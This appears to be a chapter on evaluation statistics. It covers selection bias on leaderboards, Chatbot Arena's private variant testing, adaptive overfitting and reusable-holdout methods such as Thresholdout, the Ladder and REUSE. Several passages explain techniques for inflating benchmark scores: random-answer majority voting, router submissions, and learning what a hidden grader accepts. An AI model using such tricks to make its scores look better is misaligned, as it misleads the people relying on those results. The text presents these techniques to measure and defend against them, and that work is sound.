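Related models' scores don't always share most of their noise. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) studied versions of the open model Qwen2.5 on two tests. The correlation between the models' results was 0.90 across individual questions but 0.46 for the average of the two test scores. The smaller test, with 1,319 questions, contributed 91% of the noise in that average, and the models' results were less alike on it. When Yang and Chen resampled whole subjects instead of single questions in the larger test, the correlation for the average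 rose to 0.92.

Retesting the winner on new prompts removes the bias. The winner's advantage came from the original 400 prompts, so its expected score on 400 new ones is 97% again, with the usual standard error. The developer should report only the new score, because averaging it with the old one would keep half the bias. Retesting several checkpoints and choosing the best one again would bring the bias back. Using the scores to guide further training creates a separate risk of adaptive overfitting.

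Choosing the best-scoring checkpoint still makes sense when the checkpoints differ in their true pass rates. If those rates have a standard deviation of τ and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of σ, then on average a fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²) of the winner's apparent lead over the average checkpoint is real. With τ = 0.5 points and σ = 0.85 points, about 0.5 points of an apparent lead of about 1.8 points are real.

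The same bias affects public leaderboards. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated it for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. They repeatedly drew smaller random samples of the tasks, ranked 173 models on each sample, and measured how far the winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full test. After scaling for the sample size, they estimated that the leaders' score of 79.2% was 0.9 points too high. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

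The correction was checked by choosing the winner on half of the tasks and scoring it on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the winner's score was 2.38 points too high on average before correction, and the remaining error was 0.73 points. The bias can be small near the ceiling, where scores vary less. On one customer-service test, a leading score of 98.25% fell only to 98.07%. A larger test also reduces the bias, but halving it takes about four times as many tasks.

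### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

On the website Chatbot Arena, people enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores similar to Elo ratings in chess. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2 million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard.

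Singh and colleagues found that some providers tested many variants privately and could choose which one to publish. Before releasing Llama 4, Meta tested 27 variants, or 43 including those on the image leaderboard. Google tested 10 and Amazon 7. To measure the effect of noise, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. They also simulated the gain from private testing but reported it inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

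The operators, Arena, replied that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference was ordinary noise. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a provider who can publish the higher of two noisy scores gains even when the models are identical. Arena's objection to the simulation is stronger. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, points out that the simulated gain depends on an arbitrary choice of how much the scores vary. The simulated gain also combines the benefit of finding a better variant, which is a legitimate use of a benchmark, with the benefit of picking a lucky one.

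In Arena's own simulation, choosing the best of 50 variants with 3,000 votes raised the score by about 11 points. A rough calculation gives a similar gain of about 13 points for the best of 27 identical variants, since a score based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6 points. Cohere's identical copies had 95% margins of about 20 points, and with that much noise the gain would be about 21. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) resampled 4,676 Arena contests and found gains of 32 to 56 points for the best of 27.

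Singh and colleagues describe private testing as an undisclosed privilege, while Arena says that its policy has been public since March 2024 and that any provider can test multiple variants. Singh and colleagues also found that training on Arena data raised a model's win rate on the ArenaHard test from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by a language model, so the result doesn't show that the model would gain as much on the live leaderboard.

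Arena argues that selection bias disappears as new votes arrive. This is true if the released model is the one Arena tested, because new votes gradually outweigh the lucky early ones. Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, treats scores from private testing as preliminary until the model has enough new votes after its release. On a fixed safety benchmark, the bias remains until someone writes new prompts.

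Outsiders seldom know how many variants a developer tried, so Yang and Chen calculate how many the developer could have tried before a published lead stopped being significant. Depending on how similar the variants are, 27 of them require the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. Yang and Chen applied the method to 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks open models. Even before any correction for private testing, only three of the leads were significant, and one of those would stop being significant if the developer had tried three or more variants.

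## How reusing a test set misleads, and how often it has

Picking the best of 20 finished checkpoints inflates a score once, but a developer who repeatedly tests a model and changes the training in response to the scores can inflate it much further. The standard error formula assumes that the prompts were sampled independently of the model, so they are as likely to be unusually easy for it as unusually hard. That assumption fails once earlier scores on the same prompts have shaped the model. Each score carries a little information about those particular prompts, and each decision based on it passes some of that information to the next model. This is called adaptive overfitting, and it can happen even if no test question has leaked.

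### A high score from random answers

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) demonstrated the problem for Kaggle, a website that runs machine learning competitions. Kaggle keeps the right answers secret and splits the test questions into two parts. Contestants see their scores on the public part throughout the competition, while the private part decides the final ranking.

Suppose the public part has n yes-or-no questions. A contestant who knows nothing about the subject can proceed as follows:

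1. Submit k lists of random answers.
2. Keep the lists that score above 50%.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the kept lists give.

A random list's score has a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), so the kept lists score about 0.4/√n above 50% on average. Each of them is therefore slightly more likely to be right than wrong about any given question. With about k/2 lists voting, the right answer's expected lead grows in proportion to k, while the random variation in the vote grows only in proportion to √k. The final submission's expected score is approximately

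expected score = Φ(0.56 × √(k/n))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. On a 400-question test, the formula gives these scores:

| Random submissions | Expected public score | Expected score on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 56% | 50% |
| 100 | 61% | 50% |
| 400 | 71% | 50% |
| 1,600 | 87% | 50% |

Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 4,000 answers used for the public score and 8,000 held out. The public score kept rising with more submissions, while the score on the held-out answers stayed near 50%. Rounding the published scores doesn't prevent this unless the rounding error exceeds about 1/√n, which is 5 points on a 400-question test.

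When scores are already near the maximum, the attack can raise them less, but it needs fewer submissions. Suppose two models each fail 1% of prompts and never fail the same one, so each fails four prompts on a 400-prompt test. A developer builds 100 systems that send each prompt to one of the two models at random. Only the eight prompts that one of the models fails can affect the score, and a majority vote of the systems that scored above 99% would usually pass all 400. On new prompts, the combined system would still fail 1% of the time.

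Honest developers do something similar in ordinary development without meaning to, because they try many small changes, keep those that raise the score and combine them in the next model.

### How large a test needs to be

For models chosen before anyone sees a score, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the error. The chance that one model's score on n prompts is wrong by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2nε²), and for k models the chance that any score is that wrong is at most k times as large. Setting this limit equal to δ gives the number of prompts needed:

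n = ln(2k/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of at most 1 point with 95% confidence, testing one model takes about 18,400 prompts and testing 1,000 models takes about 53,000. These numbers are too high near the ceiling, where scores vary less than the inequality allows for. More importantly, the number of prompts grows slowly, with log k, so testing 1,000 times as many models takes only 2.9 times as many prompts.

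When each model depends on earlier scores, the calculation has to cover every model the developer might have built. A score on n prompts can take n + 1 values, and each value could lead to a different next model. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) points out that k rounds can therefore involve up to (n + 1)^(k−1) possible models. Putting that number into the formula in place of k replaces ln k with roughly k·ln n. The danger is real, because the random-answer attack produces a bias proportional to √(k/n), and keeping that bias constant requires the test to grow in proportion to k.

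Organisers can reduce this growth by adding noise to the scores they release, but only up to a point. Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*, proved under a standard cryptographic assumption that no efficient method can use n samples to accurately answer more than about n² adaptively chosen questions. In the worst case, the test must therefore grow at least in proportion to √k. The table shows how many times larger the test must be than for a single model, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors in the last two columns.

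| Models tested | Fixed in advance (log k) | Adaptive, best use of noise (√k) | Adaptive, exact scores (k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.2 | 10 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 3.5 | 100 | 10,000 |

The adaptive columns describe what a determined attacker could achieve. How much overfitting developers cause in practice is an empirical question.

### New test sets for old benchmarks

Researchers had spent about a decade tuning image classifiers on two collections of labelled pictures, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues published *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They made new test sets of 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10, using the original image sources and following the original labelling procedures as closely as they could. All the models were less accurate on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10.

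Chance could not explain drops that large, which left adaptive overfitting and distribution shift. To separate the two, Recht and colleagues compared older and newer models. Newer models had more opportunity to overfit, so overfitting should have made their gains smaller on the new images. Instead, each extra point on the old test corresponded to 1.69 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.11 on the new ImageNet test, and the ranking hardly changed. They also recovered the original ImageNet scores almost exactly by using only the easiest candidate images. They concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that adaptive overfitting probably did not explain the drops.

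This argument is weaker for scores near 100%, because a harder test spreads out models that were crowded together there. The best CIFAR-10 model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 4.5%, a factor of 2.8, while an old method's rose from 14.4% to 26.9%, a factor of 1.9. The stable ranking makes heavy overfitting by the top models unlikely. But with a margin of error of about 1 point on each new score, the experiment could have missed overfitting of a fraction of a point.

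### Over 100 Kaggle competitions

Kaggle usually splits its test questions at random, so the public and private parts are equally difficult on average. A consistent gap between the two scores is therefore better evidence of overfitting than a drop on a newly made test. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. It focused on the 34 that used plain accuracy, and in nearly all of these the public and private scores agreed closely, even in one with 35,000 submissions.

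Five of the 34 competitions had larger gaps, and all five had defects. One had a non-random split. Another had about 4,000 recordings from only seven people, so its effective sample size was very small. The other three had public or private test sets of 90 to 209 examples. Among the top 10% of submissions in the four busiest competitions, the largest systematic gap was about 1 point. Statistical tests found more large gaps than chance alone should produce, especially among the top submissions. Roelofs and colleagues warn that these tests treat submissions as independent, even though many contestants use similar models.

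*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a later review of 15 years of competitions, also found that public and private scores generally rise together, though with considerable variation.

Contestants who pursue the public score do sometimes overfit to it. In a competition to detect Higgs bosons, one team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. It led the public ranking but finished eighth, according to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020). The fall in rank is weak evidence of overfitting by itself, because the top ten scores were close and noise alone can reorder such scores. The better evidence is that the team's results peaked sharply on the public data but not on the private data.

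These findings are less reassuring for saturated safety benchmarks. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for protection against adaptive overfitting, far more than HarmBench or AdvBench contains. They also describe effects below 1 point as small, which is fair for a competition where accuracy is around 55%, but the leading models on a saturated test differ by no more than 1 point.

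### Why developers overfit less than they could

One explanation is that developers keep testing similar models. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models and found that two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average. If the models had made their mistakes independently, the figure would have been 62%. When models succeed and fail on the same images, their scores are too high or too low together, so testing more of them is less likely to turn up one that scores well by luck. Without accounting for similarity, the standard calculation shows that about 257,000 models, fixed in advance, can be tested on ImageNet's 50,000 test images with every score within a percentage point of the model's true accuracy. Accounting for similarity roughly quadruples that number.

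High agreement between two models is weak evidence that they are similar when both score near the ceiling. If each fails 1% of prompts independently, they will still agree on about 98% of them. To judge whether similarity offers any protection on a refusal test, an evaluator would have to check how many failures the models share.

Blum and Hardt suggest a different explanation, that researchers mostly respond to clear improvements on the best previous score. A researcher who ignores every other result learns very little about the test set from each attempt. In the random-answer attack, for example, fewer and fewer lists would set a new record, leaving few to combine. Blum and Hardt turned this idea into a scoring method, the Ladder, which releases a new score only when it is clearly better than the last one released.

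Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, proved that the worst-case bias from reusing a test set shrinks as the number of possible answers grows, because a score then gives less information about which answers are right. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, but a refusal test marked only as pass or fail has two possible outcomes, so it probably gets little of this protection.

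### Tuning directly on the test set

Developers normally choose training settings, such as the learning rate, on separate validation data. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the gain in test score from using the test data instead. They tested eight types of model on each of two image and three language benchmarks, with 30 runs for each type on each benchmark. In every run, they divided the data afresh, trained a model with each of 30 random settings, and selected one model by its validation score and one by its test score. The gain is the difference between these two models' test scores. The experiment required training 36,000 models.

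The gain was statistically significant for all 40 combinations of model type and benchmark, but mostly small. It was 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, 0.7 to 1.6 on the other image benchmark, and 1.0 to 1.6 on MRPC, a test of recognising paraphrases. In 48% of the CIFAR-10 runs, both methods selected the same model, so the gain was zero. When Fregonara and colleagues rescored the selected CIFAR-10 models on the new images Recht and colleagues had collected, the gain could no longer be distinguished from noise.

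Tuning on the test data hardly affected the rankings. The models stayed in the same order on three benchmarks, and on each of the other two, one pair of neighbouring models swapped places. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that the practice does little harm to comparisons if everyone does it.

Tuning on the test set can change which model ranks first if only some developers do it. On MRPC, the best model scored 86.2% and the runner-up 86.0% when both were tuned on the validation set. Tuning on the test set raised the runner-up's score to 87.1%, which would have put it first if the other model had been tuned on the validation set. Readers of a safety report rarely know which developers used the benchmark during training.

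The experiment also gives little evidence about long-term reuse. Random search draws its settings without using earlier scores, so the experiment measures the benefit of choosing the best of 30, as in the checkpoint example, instead of the effect of many successive adjustments. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that their results cover one search at a time, whereas many research groups may reuse a public benchmark for years.

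### Feedback on several tasks

The explanation that developers respond only to clear records works best when a benchmark has a single score. Suppose a developer tests 100 equally good models one after another. On average, about 5 of them will set a record for the overall score. If the benchmark also reports ten categories whose scores vary independently, about 28 of the models will set a record in at least one category. All of these records are due to luck, but each gives the developer a reason to keep a model that is no better than the others.

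Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, analyse a benchmark with d criteria, which users may weight however they like when deciding which model is best. The organiser has to report only the best score so far under the requested weights. For any fixed d, the required test size still grows with log k. But it also grows exponentially with d, and once d is around a constant times log k, it reaches √k, as in the general worst case. Because log k grows slowly, a modest number of criteria can be enough to reach that worst case. A similar limit applies even if the organiser reveals only which model is approximately best.

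They then attacked four existing language model benchmarks, each with five to ten tasks. They divided the questions into a reused set, which supplied the scores, and a held-out set. Their random submissions were routers, which send each question to one of two real models. The final submission combined selected routers by majority vote. In one version of the attack, the attacker saw an overall score only when a router set a new record. In the other, the attacker saw a router's scores on every task, unless an earlier submission had been at least as good on all tasks and better on one.

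The table shows the 90th percentile, across 250 trials, of the gap between the best published score and the best held-out score. Nine in ten trials had a gap no larger than the one shown. A false winner is a final router that ranks first among the real models on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones.

| Benchmark | Reused questions | Gap with task scores | Gap with one score | False winners with task scores | False winners with one score |
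|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 1,064 | 6.4 points | 3.9 points | 93% | 56% |
| LiveBench | 204 | 10.5 points | 7.2 points | 88% | 76% |
| HELM Lite | 2,721 | 4.6 points | 2.0 points | 99% | 1% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 1,278 | 11.9 points | 3.5 points | 100% | 61% |
| Average | | 8.4 points | 4.1 points | 95% | 49% |

No final router ranked first on the held-out questions in any trial, so every apparent win was false. The two versions of the attack differed mainly in how much feedback they received. With task scores, the attack received feedback on an average of between about 530 and 13,000 random routers. When it saw only overall records, the average was fewer than three. On HELM Lite, the single-score version almost never received feedback, so its 2-point gap must come mostly from ordinary differences between the two sets of questions. These differences also explain part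 of the gap with task scores.

Hiding small improvements helped but didn't solve the problem. When Allouah and Duchi required a router to improve by more than half a point before its scores appeared, the false-winner rate on HELM Capabilities was still 67% when they showed task scores and 8% when they showed a single score.

These attacks were deliberate and used 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the other benchmarks. Allouah and Duchi do not establish how often ordinary development causes the same problem.

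### Safety reports with many categories

None of these experiments used a safety benchmark, so applying their results to safety reports is an inference. A developer who checks ten harm categories, over-refusal and several languages after each training run gets much more feedback than one who sees only an overall pass rate. Using those scores to choose the next model risks overfitting to the test set, even if the developer never publishes them. Publishing them extends the risk to other developers, who can use the same categories to guide their own work.

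Reusing a test set misleads more when its categories are small. If a 400-prompt test has ten equal categories, a single failure lowers a category's score by 2.5 points. A developer who responds by adding training examples for that category may fix a general weakness or only the model's response to that prompt, and the next score on the same test will be the same either way. On a public refusal test, the developer can also read the failed prompts and already knows that each should be refused, so fitting the test takes far fewer attempts than an attack with random routers.

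Saturation partly protects against overfitting to a reused test set, because perfect scores give a developer little to act on. A model that fails 1% of prompts will pass every prompt in a 40-prompt category about two-thirds of the time. Replacing the category scores with a single score would give developers even less to act on, but it would also hide regressions, such as a rise in over-refusal that offsets an improvement on harmful requests. It is better to keep the category scores and use one set of prompts to guide development and another to support the published claim.

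## Holdouts designed to be used many times

A holdout is test data that developers never see. It is reliable the first time it is used, but once developers use its scores to guide later models, those models can overfit to it, which is called adaptive overfitting. Writing new prompts for every check solves this but soon becomes expensive. Since 2015, computer scientists have designed methods for reusing one hidden set many times by limiting what developers learn from each check.

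### Thresholdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a method called Thresholdout. It needs an open set, which the developer can study freely, and a hidden set of the same kind. Applied to a safety test, it would handle each submitted model as follows:

1. Calculate the model's pass rates on the open prompts and on the hidden prompts.
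2. Add random noise to a fixed threshold, such as 4 points.
3. If the two pass rates differ by less than the noisy threshold, return the open pass rate.
4. If they differ by more, return the hidden pass rate with noise added, and deduct one reveal from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, stop answering.

The developer already knows the open pass rate, so in step 3 they learn only that the two scores are close. A developer who isn't overfitting can therefore check a very large number of times without using up the budget.

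Dwork and colleagues tested the method on random data with nothing to learn. They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random measurements and a random yes-or-no label, and put half in an open set and half in a hidden set. A simulated analyst looked for measurements that seemed to predict the label, kept those that correlated with it in the same direction in both sets, and combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. No classifier can be right more than 50% of the time on new data of this kind, but with an ordinary holdout this one scored over 63% on both sets, because the analyst had already used the hidden set to choose the measurements. With Thresholdout and a 4-point threshold, the classifier essentially did not overfit to the hidden set, and the reported accuracy was off by at most about 4 points.

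A method that returned no information would also prevent overfitting, so another experiment included a weak signal in 20 of the measurements. The best possible classifier would have been right about 61% of the time. With Thresholdout, the analyst still found a good classifier.

An error of 4 points is small in these experiments but far too large on a saturated test. If a model scores 99% on the open prompts and 97% on the hidden ones, the reported score could still be 99%. A narrower threshold would help only if the test were large. For a model with a true pass rate of 99%, scores on two 400-prompt sets differ by more than 1 point about 11% of the time by chance. With a 1-point threshold, most of those gaps would use up a reveal.

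### Why hiding single prompts keeps the score valid

The noise in Thresholdout comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics that reveal very little about any one person in the data. A method is differentially private with parameter ε if replacing one item in the data changes the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e^ε. For small ε this factor is about 1 + ε, so ε = 0.01 allows a change of about 1%.

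To see why this prevents overfitting, suppose the evaluator swaps one hidden prompt for a new one before testing begins. The removed prompt can't have influenced the developer, so on average the final model fails it at the true failure rate. Every answer the developer received would have been almost as likely with the original prompt in place, so the developer would probably have built the same models. The final model must therefore fail the original prompt at nearly the true rate, and the same argument applies to every other hidden prompt. If ε is 0.01 and the true failure rate is 1%, the failure rate on the hidden prompts will average at least 0.99%.

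The argument holds for any strategy the developer uses, including choosing each model based on all earlier answers. As Hardt (2015) explains in *The reusable holdout*, a series of differentially private answers is itself differentially private, although ε grows with each answer.

The protection makes the answers less precise. In Dwork and colleagues' analysis, ε = B/(τn), where B is the number of reveals, n is the number of hidden items and τ sets the amount of noise. With 10,000 items, one reveal and τ at 1 point, ε is 0.01, but the noise added to the revealed score has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, several times the gap between leading models on a saturated test.

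The simplest version of the guarantee allows τ²n reveals, where n is the number of prompts. A 10,000-prompt test allows one reveal with τ at 1 point, and a 400-prompt test needs τ at 5 points to allow one. Hardt writes that the permitted number of uses grows roughly with the square of the holdout's size. This is true of a more advanced version, but with τ at 1 point and the constant that the paper proves, the advanced version allows more reveals than the simplest one only above about 100 million prompts. The experiments used less noise than the proof requires, and Dwork and colleagues say that the proof's values are not meant for direct use.

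Limiting the number of possible answers also protects a holdout, without adding noise. Suppose a developer has made 100 checks, each answered yes or no, with at most two yes answers. Only 5,051 different records of answers are possible. The developer's next model depends on the hidden prompts only through this record, so the usual test is valid for any one record. The chance of a false result is therefore at most 5,051 times what it would be on new prompts, and the evaluator can compensate with a stricter test. Dwork and colleagues used this argument for a companion method called SparseValidate, and the Ladder and REUSE also depend on counting possible records.

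### The Ladder

The Ladder, by Blum and Hardt, publishes only the best score so far. The organiser chooses a step size, say half a percentage point. If a new model beats the published score by more than the step, the organiser publishes the new model's score, rounded to the nearest half point. Otherwise the published score stays the same. If the published score is 98%, a model that scores 98.25% doesn't change it, and one that scores 99% raises it to 99%.

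With half-point steps, the published score can rise at most 200 times between 0% and 100%, however many models developers submit, which keeps the number of possible score histories small. The error shrinks with the cube root of the test size and grows very slowly with the number of submissions. The guarantee is too weak for small tests, since the paper's bound requires tens of millions of items to keep the error within 1 point over 100 submissions. That figure allows for a score that starts at 0%, whereas a score that starts at 98% can rise only a few times.

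Blum and Hardt also designed a practical version without a fixed step, which publishes a new score when the improvement exceeds one standard error of the paired difference. The random-answer attack described in the last section inflated published scores much less under this version than under Kaggle's ordinary rules. When they replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition on photo quality, the top ten changed only slightly. The competition had shown little overfitting, so the replay shows that the method does little harm to an ordinary ranking.

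This version of the Ladder assumes that error rates are not close to zero. If a new model passes two prompts that the old one fails on a 400-prompt refusal test, and their results are otherwise identical, the improvement of 2 prompts exceeds the standard error of about 1.4. The Ladder would therefore publish the new score, although two equally safe models that disagree on two prompts produce this result a quarter of the time. A saturated benchmark needs an exact statistical test instead.

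The Ladder is also unsuitable for detecting regressions. If a developer submits a less safe model, the published score stays at the old best, as it would for an equally safe one.

Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, improved the guarantee by adding randomness to the method, so that a tenfold reduction in error takes about 316 times as many items instead of 1,000. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculated that the number of items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant controls. An organiser who keeps a separate best score for each team therefore needs to stop teams from registering more than once.

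### Several criteria at once

A safety report has several scores, and a model that doesn't set an overall record may still be the best choice for someone who cares mainly about one of them. Suppose the leading model refuses every harmful request but also many harmless ones, while a new model answers every harmless request but also many harmful ones. A ladder that scored models only on refusing harmful requests would discard the new model, even though a user who considers only over-refusal would prefer it.

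The Frontier Ladder, by Allouah and Duchi, avoids this by looking for the weighting that most favours the new model over those already on record. If the model wins by a clear margin under that weighting, the method adds noise to the model's scores and records them. Otherwise the record stays the same. The method also adds noise to the comparison with the margin, as Thresholdout does, and the organiser limits the number of additions to the record in advance.

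Every addition gives developers information, so the required test size depends on how many additions are possible. Far fewer are possible if users may consider only one criterion at a time than if they may combine the criteria in any proportion. With ten criteria and a 5-point margin, at most 201 models could in turn become the best on some criterion. An organiser can therefore make a hidden set last longer by deciding in advance which comparisons to support, but some users will then lack the comparison they need. Allouah and Duchi leave open whether any method can keep such comparisons useful and valid with test sets of realistic size.

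### REUSE

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduces REUSE, a stricter method for AI systems that repeatedly propose changes to their own prompts, code or training and keep those that raise their benchmark score. In each round, the evaluator compares one or more candidate versions with the current system on the same hidden tasks. It reports which candidate it has accepted, if any, but no scores.

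The evaluator uses a one-sided exact test on the discordant tasks. The significance threshold depends on the history so far. Let α be the total error budget, t the current round, p the number of earlier acceptances and K the number of candidates per round. Each comparison then receives

δ = α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p + 1)]

where C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose which of the earlier rounds ended in an acceptance. Multiplying it by K^p gives the number of possible histories with p acceptances, and the last factor of K covers the candidates in the current round. The terms in t and p divide the budget among rounds and numbers of acceptances. The error allowances for every comparison under every possible history then add up to at most α. With α at 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that every accepted change in the whole run is a real improvement.

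The evaluator can split each allowance in two, using one part for the acceptance test and the other for a lower bound on the size of the gain. The sum of these bounds is a certified minimum for the total improvement. The evaluator keeps it for auditing and doesn't show it to the system during the search.

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a tabular classification task, not a safety test. A small language model, Qwen2.5 7B, proposed up to eight changes per round to a program that sorts records of forest land into two classes. They did 30 runs of 200 rounds for each rule and test size. A promoted change counted as false if it brought no improvement on 50,000 examples that none of the rules used. The table gives the results for a reused test set of 2,000 examples, with the shares of false promotions calculated from the reported counts.

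| Rule for accepting a change | Acceptances per run | False share | Final true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population search that keeps the top scorers | 14.3 | 20.7% | 6.7 points |
| Largest gain on the test set | 13.0 | 19.2% | 7.0 points |
| Exact or approximate paired test at 5% each time | 6.4 | 2.1% | 6.5 points |
| Bonferroni over all 1,600 comparisons | 1.3 | 0% | 2.4 points |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0% | 7.0 points |

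REUSE made no false promotions and achieved almost the same final gain as accepting the largest improvement. It did much better than Bonferroni, probably because it sets aside more of its budget for early rounds. If half of each allowance goes to the acceptance test, REUSE's first-round threshold is 25 times as lenient as Bonferroni's.

The Bonferroni rule also made no false promotions, even though it lacks REUSE's protection against adaptive overfitting, so the experiment doesn't show that this protection was necessary. REUSE's advantage was much smaller on a larger test of 10,000 examples, where it achieved 7.2 points and Bonferroni 6.9. False promotions did little damage to the final system in this task, but they matter more when a developer cites each accepted change as evidence of greater safety.

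### From eight discordant prompts to 21

Gains of 7 points produce plenty of discordant examples, but a saturated refusal test produces few. Suppose a developer uses REUSE with a 5% budget, submits one candidate per round, and spends half of each allowance on the acceptance test. In round 1, δ is 0.05/4 = 0.0125, so the p-value must be at most 0.00625. If all k discordant prompts favour the new model, the one-sided p-value is (1/2)ᵏ, which is 0.0078 for seven prompts and 0.0039 for eight, so the new model needs at least eight discordant prompts to pass.

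In round 10, two earlier acceptances could have occurred in any of 36 pairs of rounds. The allowance is 0.05/(110 × 12 × 36), or about 0.00000105, and half of it goes to the test. The minimum is now 21 prompts.

| Round | Earlier acceptances | Discordant prompts needed, all favouring the new model | Gap on 400 prompts | Gap on 12,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8 | 2.0 points | 0.07 points |
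| 2 | 1 | 11 | 2.75 points | 0.09 points |
| 10 | 0 | 14 | 3.5 points | 0.12 points |
| 10 | 2 | 21 | 5.25 points | 0.18 points |
| 100 | 2 | 35 | 8.75 points | 0.29 points |

These are best cases. If the new model fails one prompt that the old one passes, it needs ten prompts in its favour in round 1 instead of eight.

REUSE can therefore never certify that a new model beats an old one with only five failures, which is already too few for an ordinary two-sided test. REUSE makes repeated use valid, but it needs more discordant prompts than the ordinary test because it has to cover so many possible histories.

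A developer can save some of the budget by planning a shorter series, since the method works with any division that doesn't exceed the total. With at most ten rounds and three acceptances, an equal division raises the requirement in round 1 from eight prompts to 11, but lowers the requirement in round 10, after two acceptances, from 21 to 16.

Adding prompts helps much more. If the failure rate falls from 1% to 0.5% and the new model fails only prompts that the old one also failed, REUSE needs about 2,050 prompts for 80% power in round 1 and about 4,950 in round 10 after two acceptances. A single two-sided exact test on new prompts needs 1,580. Reuse on this scale is practical with a hidden set of 12,000 prompts but not with one of 400.

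### What the guarantees assume

Thresholdout works well only if the open and hidden prompts are equally difficult. If the hidden prompts are harder by more than the threshold, almost every check uses up a reveal, whether or not the developer has overfitted. Writing one large pool of prompts and dividing it at random into the two sets avoids this. Near-duplicates should go in the same set, because a model trained on the open version of a request will probably pass the hidden version too. The two scores would then agree even if the model had learned little about other requests. REUSE doesn't need matching open prompts, but its hidden prompts must be a random sample of the requests that the claim covers.

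All of these guarantees also depend on developers learning about the hidden set only through the evaluator's answers. Testing a language model means sending it the prompts. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can record those prompts, and adding noise to the scores does not prevent this.

Google DeepMind is trying to solve this with special hardware. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) describes tests in cryptographically secure environments. According to Collab365's *Google tests model benchmarks without revealing questions*, the evaluators keep their prompts private and the developer does the same with the model's weights. The pilot tests a Gemini Flash Lite model, and the partners include MLCommons and Singapore's AI Safety Institute.

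Even then, someone has to write the prompts, choose the grader and run the test honestly. If developers are allowed to take an official test several times and publish only the best result, selection again biases the published score upward, however well the operator guards the prompts.

### Who runs hidden safety tests

AILuminate, a group of benchmarks from the industry consortium MLCommons, has the largest hidden safety set described here. Its main safety test covers 12 hazard categories and, MLCommons states, has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private official prompts in each language. Suppliers wrote more than twice the number of prompts required, and MLCommons then divided them into the practice and official tests, according to its *Robust Assessment Standard*. Splitting the prompts after they were written makes the two sets more likely to match.

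If the prompts were independent, a model with a 1% failure rate would have a standard error of only 0.09 points on the official test. Results for individual categories are much less precise. If the 12 categories are equal in size, each has 1,000 prompts, and an unpaired comparison within one category has 80% power to detect a halving of the failure rate only if the initial rate is about 4.5% or higher.

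MLCommons expects developers to train towards the benchmark. MLCommons' naming policy describes the offline practice test as a tool for "iterative in-house alignment" of AI systems to AILuminate. MLCommons' *Technical Users* sets out the different versions:

| Version | Prompts | Grader | Publishable under the MLCommons name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | 1,200 | Open source | No |
| Offline practice | 12,000 | Open source | No |
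| Online practice | 12,000 | Private | No |
| Official | Full secret set | Private | Yes |

This arrangement separates the prompts that guide development from those that support a published claim. It gives less protection against overfitting to the grader, because the online practice test uses AILuminate's private grader. A developer could learn which phrasings the grader accepts and raise the model's score on the hidden prompts without making the model safer. To detect this, people would have to check a sample of the answers from the official test.

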